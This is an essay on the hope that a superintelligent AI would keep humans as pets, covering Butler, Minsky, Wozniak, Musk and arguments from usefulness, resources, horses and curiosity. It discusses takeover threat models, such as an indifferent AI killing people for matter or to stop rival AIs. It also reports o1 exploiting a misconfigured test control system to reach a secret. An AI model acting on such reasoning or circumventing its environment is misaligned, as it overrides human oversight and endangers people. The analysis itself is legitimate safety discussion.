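# The hope that superintelligent AI would keep humans as pets

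## Who said that AI would keep humans as pets, and was it meant as a hope?

Some people expect that artificial intelligence (AI) far smarter than humans would let us live because it would find us useful, interesting or lovable, much as people keep dogs, horses and zoo animals. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, but most people know it from a single remark by a famous engineer or scientist that machines will keep us as pets.

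Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. What it would do depends on its goals. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want, and an AI whose goals differ from that is misaligned. A misaligned AI may be indifferent to people rather than hostile. An indifferent AI gives human lives no weight in its goals and would treat people roughly as a builder treats the ants on a plot of land. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was describing this kind of AI when he wrote that it could use the atoms in your body for something else.

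In philosophy, a thing has instrumental value if it is valued as a means to something else, and terminal value if it is valued for its own sake. A shepherd who keeps a dog only to move sheep values it instrumentally, and may give it up when a cheaper way to move sheep comes along. Someone who looks after an old dog that no longer works values it terminally.

The pet idea is mostly a hope about AI that nobody managed to align. It holds that a superintelligence with goals of its own would still keep people around, either because they were useful to it or because it valued them for their own sake. If alignment succeeds, humans live well because the AI's makers wanted them to, and this hope is unnecessary.

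### Butler, Minsky and Shannon

An early version, and the most fully argued, is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. He published it under the pen name Cellarius in June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than plants or animals had ever changed, and that human use did for them what natural selection does for living things. He concluded that people were building their own successors. Once the machines ruled, man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", and Butler thought man would probably be better off tame than wild.

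Butler thought the machines would treat people kindly because they could not exist without them. They would need people to build their young, feed them, repair them when sick and turn the dead ones into new machines. But he recognized that this dependence would be total only until machines could reproduce without help. Machinery was already helping to make machinery in 1863, though he thought the courtship and marriage of steam engines a very remote prospect. He ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

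It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since he was plainly enjoying himself when he imagined steam engines flirting. A 1935 article in the same newspaper, archived in Papers Past, called the letter the most notable of his contributions and noted that he later developed its ideas in his satirical novel *Erewhon*. Taken at face value, the letter predicts that machines will treat humans kindly but still recommends fighting them.

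The best-known version of the remark came a century later and includes no argument from dependence. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach also interviewed Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, who feared that machines designing better machines could get out of control. Minsky said that nobody could simply unplug a computer that ran a country's defenses or economy, and that once computers had control, people might never get it back. Humans would then survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

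The line was a warning. Darrach immediately went on to call the scenario a catastrophe, and Minsky told him that he had warned the Pentagon, which funded most of the research, "again and again". Minsky gave no reason why machines would keep humans as pets, and said it would depend on luck.

The quote is famous, but it is not certain that Minsky used those exact words. Darrach was a careless reporter who misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald". His article also quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, and Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him. Historians of AI usually take that complaint to be about the forecast, and it is unclear whether he also disowned the pets line. The line fits everything else he told Darrach about control, so it is probably close to what he thought at the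 time.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared humans to dogs in an interview for *Omni* magazine (Liversidge, 1987, *Profile of Claude Shannon*). Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, and Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". He did not say who would hold power or whether the robots would look after anybody.

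The version in circulation is harsher because it joins the dog comparison to a second sentence in which Shannon cheers for the machines. That sentence resembles his answer to a different question earlier in the interview. Liversidge had asked whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong, and Shannon replied, "I am rooting for machines." Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, passed on the spliced quotation within a week of Shannon's death. It was still circulating in August 2026, when TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* ran it under a headline calling it a warning about superintelligent AI, although the article's text describes it as a picture of companionship and "mutual love and respect".

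Neither reading has much support in the interview. Shannon told Liversidge he did not know whether machines would replace people, and called it a hard question. Two years later, according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he still thought that machines could think but doubted that they "would take over". A person can also root for machines without trusting them. Darrach had met the same attitude in 1970 in Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, who said that if it came to a choice between humans and machines, his loyalties lay with intelligent life in whatever medium it arose, but made no promise about how the machines would behave if they won.

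### Wozniak changes his mind

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, made the comparison famous as a comfort, three months after he had been gloomy about it. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans, "no question". Entis reported on the interview in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, including Wozniak's question whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as "ants that get stepped on". An extract on the blog Afflictor describes him as feeling foreboding about the technology but still wanting to push it forward.

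By early May, Wozniak was dismissing the worry. MacDailyNews' *Woz* (2015) quoted him as saying that the machines had won 200 years ago, when people made them too important, and "that makes us the family pet". His remark is close to Butler's closing one about servitude. It describes how much people already rely on machines and has little to do with how a superintelligence would treat them.

Wozniak reversed his view in June, at the Freescale Technology Forum in Austin, Texas. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reported for *Fortune* that the prospect of AI in charge had once scared him but now comforted him. He said it would "turn out really good for humans" and was hundreds of years away in any case. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* has the fullest quotations, in which he gives three reasons for his optimism. The machines will be smarter than us, so "they'll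 realise they need us". They will also be smart enough to know that they have to keep nature, which includes humans. And they will help us because we made them: "We're at least the gods originally." He had started feeding his dog filet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others".

Wozniak made these remarks on a conference stage, and the mention of steak suggests he did not take them too seriously. Still, each remark leaves out a step that the hope depends on. Butler listed the jobs for which machines would need people, but Wozniak named none. He seems to infer that machines would need people because they would be intelligent, though a more intelligent machine ought to need less help.

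The point about nature has a similar gap. A superintelligence could know everything about ecosystems without having any stake in them, since a machine that runs on solar panels does not need bees. It could also preserve nature while keeping very few humans, just as people who protect forests cull the deer in them. Wozniak's point that we were the gods originally helps only if the machine's goals already include something like gratitude, and he did not explain why they would.

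### Musk's Labrador and house cat

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, used the same image that spring to frighten people. StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015), a notice of 21 March, promoted his interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on the radio show StarTalk by naming Musk among the prominent people worried about artificial superintelligence. Musk told Tyson that superintelligence might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If such a system could reprogram itself to be smarter, around the clock and on millions of computers, he said, "that's all she wrote". He then said that "we will be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky".

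The transcript, StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, has no speaker labels, so other reports are needed to identify who said what next. Both TweakTown and Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots* attribute the Labrador line to Musk. In TweakTown's account, Tyson said "we'll be their pets". Musk remarked that a Labrador is about the friendliest creature there is, and Tyson added that the machines would domesticate us, get rid of the violent humans and breed the docile ones. Musk went along with this. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’*, also credits Tyson with the breeding idea. TweakTown misquoted the main line, printing that we "won't" be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky, which wrongly makes being a pet the outcome to avoid.

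Musk's real concern was the machine's utility function, the quantity it tries to maximize. He told Tyson that an enormous amount depends on it. Even a goal that sounds safe, such as maximizing human happiness, might lead the machine to kill unhappy people, or to capture everyone and inject dopamine and serotonin into their brains. Musk called a Labrador's life lucky in comparison with outcomes like these.

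He returned to the image in June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology event in California. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* quotes him as saying that at any rate of progress AI would leave humans far behind, so far that "we would be a pet basically. Like a house cat". This was what he called the benign scenario, and he did not want it. "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?" he asked, in Business Insider's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*. His answer was a "neural lace", a wireless link between brain and computer that would add a digital layer to human thinking, and that surgeons might insert through the jugular vein without opening the skull. The house cat was there to make the case for the implant: if a cat's life is the best that unaided humans can expect, they had better not stay unaided.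 (Musk later took up a more hopeful argument, that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting.)

The press soon conflated the two men's views. In *Fortune*, Snyder followed Wozniak's optimistic prediction with Musk's warning that robots would treat humans like "pet Labradors", but left out the part about luck. Neowin's *Apple co-founder* cited *Fortune* as its source, attributed the Labrador phrase to Wozniak, and reduced his hundreds of years to about 100. The Independent quoted the same cheerful speech under the headline *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*. Readers of this coverage could easily think the two men agreed about humans becoming pets, but they shared only the expectation that machines would become far more intelligent than people.

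### Use, interest and affection

Minsky and Musk spoke of pets as the best that people could expect after losing control, while Butler and Wozniak gave reasons to expect good treatment. Only such reasons can be tested, and they come down to use, interest and affection. An AI might keep humans because they do something for it, as a farmer keeps a working dog. This is the reason behind Butler's repairmen and Wozniak's claim that the machines will need us. It might keep humans to study or watch them, as laboratories and zoos keep animals. Or it might be fond of them, or grateful to its makers, and so value human lives for their own sake. Wozniak's appeal to nature could fall under any of these, depending on why the machine would want to keep nature.

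An argument that a superintelligence would keep humans because they are useful does little to show that it would keep them out of interest or affection, because each of these motives can fail for different reasons. Usefulness lasts only until something else does the job more efficiently. Interest is often instrumental too, and then it depends on how much a superintelligence would still have to learn from humans, whether it would need living ones to learn it, and how many. Affection would not end when the work or the learning was done, but it is hard to explain how a machine that nobody managed to align came to care about people, and how much. The degree of care matters because even a fond owner decides what a pet eats, where it sleeps and whether it breeds.

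## Would a superintelligence have any use for humans?

An AI that had just become smarter than every human would still run on equipment that humans build and repair. Its chips would come from factories with human staff, and its electricity from a grid that human crews fix after storms. If it killed these workers, it would soon stop running. In this early period machines would need us, as Steve Wozniak claimed, and for much the same jobs that Samuel Butler had in mind.

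It is hard to say how long this period would last. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026 on his blog Noahpinion), the economist Noah Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If so, an AI could not quickly replace the industry that makes its chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the period to be short. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), he responds to a podcast listener's objection that an AI without a body needs people to act for it. He agrees that an AI on the internet would probably start by getting humans to do things, but compares it to a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann thinking at 10,000 times human speed. Human helpers would be "glacially slow" to such a mind, so it would have them build the first parts of a faster, automated industry and then do without them.

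Yudkowsky had molecular factories in mind, which nobody has built. If the AI needed ordinary robots, mines and chip plants instead, it might depend on people for decades. Even then it would have a good reason to stop relying on them, since they would be slow and might try to switch it off.

Humans might be useful to a superintelligence. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), AI researcher Katja Grace responds to the common argument that AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing off other insects and mending cracks too small for human hands. She roughly estimates that a million ants could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, which is less than a human cleaner costs. She argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want, a problem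 an AI wouldn't have with humans.

Grace also points out that a creature with no skills can still offer to get out of the way. This would help humans only if they had somewhere to go that the AI did not also want. She grants that humans will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but she sees no reason to expect this as soon as AI becomes powerful.

### Hot dogs and buns

Humans might stay useful even to an AI that did every job better, because of comparative advantage. This is the economic rule that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky does not think it will save us, but he illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

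| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is larger for buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both countries. Suppose they agree on two buns per hot dog. Freedonia bakes 60 buns in 16 hours, makes 15 hot dogs in 9 hours, and trades 30 of the buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them in 45 hours. Each country ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs, and trading has saved Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

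Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. It still makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, because the computing power produces more value in engineering. As long as computing power is limited, he argues, people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI gets.

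But in the hot dog example, Freedonia can't get rid of Sylvania. Suppose it could, and could fill Sylvania's land with workers who are as fast as its own. They would make the 45 hot dogs in 27 hours instead of 45, and Freedonia would no longer have to pay for them. Trade saves Freedonia only one hour, so it would do much better by taking the land.

Trade therefore protects humans only if what we make from our land and energy is worth more to the AI than what it could make from them itself. That seems unlikely. A field of crops typically turns about one percent of sunlight into plant matter, whereas a solar panel turns about a fifth into electricity, and a superintelligence could presumably improve on the panel. A weak AI might do better by trading than by fighting for land. But it could trade with us for some things and still take others, just as Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native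 Americans for generations and still took most of their land.

Smith accepts much of this. People and data centers both need energy and land, and he says that AI could bid up the price of energy until humans could not afford food. He answers that governments would step in, and he wants laws that limit how much land and energy AI can use. This is sensible while governments are in charge, but it offers little protection against a misaligned superintelligence that has already taken control from them.

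Luis Garicano, another economist, is more optimistic about work. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) he concludes that humans would be replaced as horses were only if three conditions held at once: AI worked without any human step, there was more computing power than tasks to use it on, and turning people's needs into new tasks for AI cost more than it was worth. He gives radiology as a case where the first condition fails. AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but hospitals still need a person to take responsibility, and demand for radiologists is at a record high.

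Garicano's model is about jobs and wages, and the people in it stay alive whether or not they have work. It can show that wages stay above zero, but they may still be too low to live on. And hospitals need a human to sign off on a scan partly because of liability laws, which an AI in control could ignore.

### Atoms

If humans were no longer worth trading with, an AI might still leave them alone. Yudkowsky (2008) gave his best-known reason for doubting this in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

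The concern is that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans, though people often take it as a prediction that AI will turn on us. The argument starts from the fact that energy and matter help with almost any goal. An AI with the goal of proving theorems can use more computers, and one with the goal of exploring the galaxy can use more fuel. Human bodies are made of matter, and the land, water and sunlight that keep them alive are resources too. An indifferent AI's goals would give it no reason to leave these alone.

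In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square meter of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. If that is right, burning the whole living world would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. But he argues that a completely indifferent AI would still do it as long as it got out more energy than it put in, since it could use both the forests and the Sun.

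A superintelligence could also kill people without touching them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze. This seems a more serious danger than being killed for raw materials, because a human body contains little that an AI could not find elsewhere, while the conditions humans need to survive are easy to destroy by accident.

The weakest step is the assumption that the AI would always want more. Plenty of people stop working once they have enough money, and an AI might be just as easily satisfied. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big* that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent, and cites o1, which OpenAI tested on a hacking exercise in 2024. When the computer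 it had to break into failed to start, o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system belonging to the test itself, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print out the secret text.

o1 showed impressive persistence, but its task had an end, and a model that tries hard to finish a task may not want anything once it is done. Yudkowsky also makes an argument that does not depend on o1: if training leaves an AI with a hundred desires, only one has to be open-ended for the AI to find a use for more energy. This is plausible, though it is a guess about how AI minds will turn out.

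### Humans could build another one

Soares adds a reason a superintelligence might kill people, besides using the matter in their bodies. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build a second. Even if the humans themselves were no threat, the second AI could be, because it would compete for everything the first one wanted. He thinks killing humans would be easier than watching them forever while they tried to evade surveillance.

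The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments under Soares's post. He accepted that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that such a civilization could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human, and that this would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

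Christiano seems to be right about an AI that has already taken control. Soares's point is stronger for an AI that is still fighting for control or already has rivals. But this is also when an AI would depend most on human workers. It might well keep the power stations staffed and lock up anyone who knew how to train another model. People would then be useful for a while, but they would live under guard.

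### Seventy-seven dollars

A common objection is that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with the Earth's small share of matter and energy, because the Solar System contains far more. Yudkowsky attributes this objection to the e/accs, or effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

It is possible to work out how small the share is. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, and by the time it reaches us it covers a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of that light. The area of the disc is πr², where r is the Earth's radius, and the area of the sphere is 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun. Dividing one by the other gives

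(r / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that collected all the Sun's energy, except for a gap that let the Earth have its usual light, would give up that fraction of its income.

In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, but he won't send it to you just because you point out how rich he is.

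So an AI would not have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky says the comparison with Arnault shows only this, and he does not claim that Arnault never gives money away. He also argues that an AI that cared about humans would not need a large Solar System. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Whether we survive depends on whether the AI wants us to, and very little on the size of space.

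The comparison leaves open whether the AI has such a motive. Christiano replied to Soares that even a tiny preference would be enough when keeping humans takes so few resources. A completely indifferent AI would lack even that preference, and Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that it would have a small reason not to fly off and leave us alone. It would be starting from Earth, and it could leave slightly earlier if it first used up the most accessible energy.

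### What happened to the horses

Horses lost most of their economic use in the twentieth century, but there are still millions of them. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. A fall that large in the human population would be the worst event in human history.

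American records support the size of the fall. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives 24.0 million horses and mules in 1910, 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak on farms at 26.7 million in 1918, which makes the drop about 88 percent. The date of 1910 is a few years too early for farms but fits the towns better, since the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 by 1925. The 1960 total was probably somewhat higher than 3.1 million, because the government surveys left out horses kept for pleasure.

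Unlike earlier inventions, the internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses at nearly everything. Anyone who had studied their history up to 1900 would have expected them to be fine. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the economics of the analogy, describes how horses stayed in work through one invention after another. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but people shipped so much more that canals did not put horses out of work. Railways did wipe out some coach routes, and the number of coaches a day between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

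Comparative advantage did not save horses, and the essay shows why with another worked example. Suppose a horse can plow one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer has three acres to plow and rents out spare capacity for hauling. With only the tractor, he spends three-fifths of the day plowing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor has time to haul 30. The horse is worth ten ton-miles a day to him, even though the tractor is better at both jobs. If those ten ton-miles earn less than it costs to feed and look after the horse, he is better off without it.

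The number of horses kept declining even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fiber for people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do something very similar with the land that feeds us.

The decline of horses and mules was slower and less brutal than the phrase "glue factory" suggests, at least in years with good records. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report, compares the yearly drop in numbers with the number slaughtered for animal food in federally inspected plants. Slaughter came to 6 percent of the drop in 1940 and 49 percent in 1956, when most of the meat went to dogs and cats. Many of the other animals probably died of old age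 on farms whose owners did not breed replacements. Humans could decline in the same way under an AI that was in no hurry, but the population would still end up very small.

Horse numbers have recovered since. Kilby cites an industry estimate of 9.2 million American horses in 2003. According to a breakdown published by the equestrian federation USEF, about 3.9 million were for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing, which leaves fewer than one in five for everything else. Most of these horses have jobs that only a horse can do, because the customers want a horse, as racing fans do even though cars are faster.

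People could keep jobs of that kind under a superintelligence only if it wanted humans the way riders want horses. Even that might not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that far fewer horses would have survived if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

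## Would a curious AI keep humans because they are interesting?

An AI that had no use for human labor might still want to watch people. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that this could save us, and the argument is part of his reasoning behind his AI company, xAI. Introducing the company on Twitter in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids combined. In 2016 he had described a less cheerful prospect, in which people would live like house cats.

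Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans would not stay in control of something vastly smarter than they are, but could still try to give it good values. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would have to be curious about everything in it, including what becomes of humanity. If it killed everyone, it would never find out, and it would gain only enough material for a few more robots or solar cells, which Musk called "a very small number".

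This is a better argument than pointing out that the Solar System is big, because it gives Musk's AI a motive for sparing people. Bernard Arnault has no reason to hand a stranger $77, but he might pay $77 to see something that interested him. As Christiano argued, even a weak motive might be enough. But Musk means to deliberately build in curiosity. Anyone who hopes that a misaligned AI would spare us out of curiosity also has to explain how it would become curious.

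### More interesting than rocks

Patel asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel said they are still less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity. He said an AI would learn very little from a slightly larger number of identical robots, and it would lose all the information that humanity could have provided.

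But the robots need not be identical. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million varieties, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He also thinks Musk compares humans only with trivial alternatives. An AI trying to see as many interesting things as possible would compare us with everything else it could make, and leaving humans alone is unlikely to be the best option.

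Musk's reply still has some force, because an AI could find humans worth keeping even if other things interested it more. A stamp collector with a million stamps may want one more without thinking it the best. If an AI valued variety in this way, it might keep humans as one kind of mind among many. But a collector needs only a few examples of each stamp, so this is a poor reason to expect the AI to keep eight billion people.

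Patel also doubted that a love of truth would make an AI kind, since Soviet and Nazi physicists had made real discoveries. Musk said that scientists trapped in such a system need not believe in it. That may be true of many of them, but it does not answer Patel's point that someone can be rigorous about physics while serving almost any cause. When Patel asked why xAI's model, Grok, would care about human consciousness, Musk conceded that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties", but he thought it was better to try.

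Some people in AI would not mind if something more interesting than humans replaced them. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, discussed the idea in 2025 with David A. Price for an essay in *The Wall Street Journal*. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, quotes him as saying that "we are the most interesting part of the universe right now", but that a time might come when we no longer are. Sutton thought it would be OK for humans to go if they were really holding the universe back. An AI could value interesting things as much as Musk does and reach the same conclusion.

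### Chimpanzees

Patel pointed out that humans are curious about the universe too, but they are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them.

Both statements are true, but chimpanzees have not done well. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as endangered and the western subspecies as critically endangered. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues estimated that the western subspecies declined by about 80 percent between 1990 and 2014. People cleared chimpanzees' forests for farms and mines, hunted them for meat and gave them diseases, but nobody set out to get rid of them. Parks help, but most western chimpanzees live outside them. An AI that treated humans as we treat chimpanzees might kill most of us without ever deciding to exterminate us.

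Curiosity is also probably not what protects chimpanzees. Curiosity led people to put many of them in laboratories. The US government kept hundreds for medical research, and scientists infected some of them with hepatitis and HIV. The government ended this research in 2015, a few years after an expert panel found most of it unnecessary. Many of the chimpanzees then went to sanctuaries because people cared what happened to them after the experiments.

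### What happens to fruit flies

Three days after the xAI launch, Scott Alexander replied to Musk on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the thinking behind the plan and agreed with Musk that programming morality into an AI raises the problem of whose morality to use. But he noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

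A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. It might also lose interest. Alexander says that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

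Some research requires leaving the subject alone. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees behave in the wild has to let them live in the wild. Musk's AI, which would be curious about where humanity goes, would be more like this biologist than like someone who breeds fruit flies. This is probably the best answer to Alexander's first objection. But such curiosity would offer humans little protection from disease or war, since those are part of how humans live. When polio broke out in 1966 among the chimpanzees Jane Goodall was studying in Tanzania, her team gave them vaccine hidden in bananas, but a purely curious observer might have preferred to see how the epidemic turned out.

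The AI might not need living people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand humans to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest. The simulations could be crude, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. Alexander admits that all this is a bit overdramatic, but a simulation that answered the AI's questions would still remove its reason to keep the originals.

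He also doubts that anyone could make an AI curious in the intended way. Developers shape an AI by rewarding some behavior and punishing other behavior, but many different goals can produce the same behavior during training. Suppose an AI passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the Solar System, which it could achieve by emptying the Solar System once it was powerful enough. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it was studying.

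Alexander acknowledges that this difficulty applies to any goal, but he thinks it is worse for curiosity because slightly wrong versions of it are so unpleasant, and because an AI built to follow its curiosity has no reason to stop when told to. If Musk instead built an AI that followed orders, he could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people.

### Finding out without enjoying it

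Musk wants to give an AI curiosity, but many people expect any very intelligent machine to enjoy discovery anyway, because a mind that never investigated anything new would miss facts it needed. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would investigate, but they do not think it would have to enjoy doing so, just as the chess program Stockfish beats the best humans without any thrill at winning.

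An AI could instead calculate how much it would gain from learning something. The value of information is the payoff you expect if you learn something before you choose, minus the best payoff you expect if you choose now. Suppose option A pays either 10 or nothing, option B always pays 6, and you can pay someone to tell you in advance what A will pay.

| | A has a 50% chance of paying | A has a 99% chance of paying |
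|---|---|---|
| Best expected payoff now | 6 (choose B) | 9.9 (choose A) |
| Expected payoff after learning | 8 | 9.96 |
| Value of information | 2 | 0.06 |

At even odds, A is worth 5 on average, so without the information you would take B and get 6. With it, you would take A half the time and get 10, and take B the other half and get 6, for an average of 8. The information is therefore worth 2. If you are already 99 percent sure that A will yield 10, you would choose A anyway, and the information helps only in the 1 percent of cases where you switch to B. It is then worth 0.06, or 3 percent as much.

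This calculation covers only questions whose possible answers you can already list, and some discoveries are complete surprises. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity may find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could notice how often such digging turns up something valuable and adopt a policy of always looking into strange squawking in the bathroom, and of digging up odd patches of ground when that takes little effort. It could improve the policy over time without taking pleasure in it. They compare offering such a machine the joy of curiosity to offering a person a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. You already open car doors when you need to get into a car, so the pill would only distract you.

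Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most likely outcome but do not say it is certain. They allow that an AI whose training rewarded exploration might come to value exploration for its own sake, much as humans did through evolution, but they expect that many such AIs would later replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. That last prediction seems less secure, because an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep valuing it.

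If an AI does rely on the calculation, it will value information about humans only if that information could change one of its decisions. People would be well worth studying while they could still switch the AI off or build a rival, because its plans would depend on what they did. After it had taken control, they could do little to affect those plans, so it would lose most of its reason to study them just when they could no longer protect themselves.

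### The noisy television

Computer scientists have been building curious programs since the early 1990s, which gives us some evidence of what happens when curiosity is itself the goal. One simple method is to reward a program whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. This drives the program into unfamiliar places, but a well-known flaw is that it also rewards watching things that are merely random. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a program in a virtual maze with a television that showed random pictures when the program changed the channel. The pictures kept surprising the program, and it took far longer to learn its way through the maze than it did without the television.

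The noisy television exposes a fault in the reward, and researchers had ways around it before Burda ran the test. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for improving its predictions, which it cannot do with static. In 2013 Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described an idealized "knowledge-seeking agent" whose reward is how much an observation changes its beliefs, and proved that it does not mistake noise for information. In practice, programmers can only approximate this measure, and noise still distracts some real systems.

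For example, suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair. It cannot predict the next toss, but the result will not change its beliefs about the coin, so it gets no reward for watching. Now suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The agent can expect to learn about 0.31 bits from the first toss. After ten heads in a row, it will be almost sure that the coin has two heads, and it can expect to learn only about 0.005 bits from the next toss. However long it watches, it can expect to learn at most one bit in total about which coin it has, because it started with only one bit of uncertainty.

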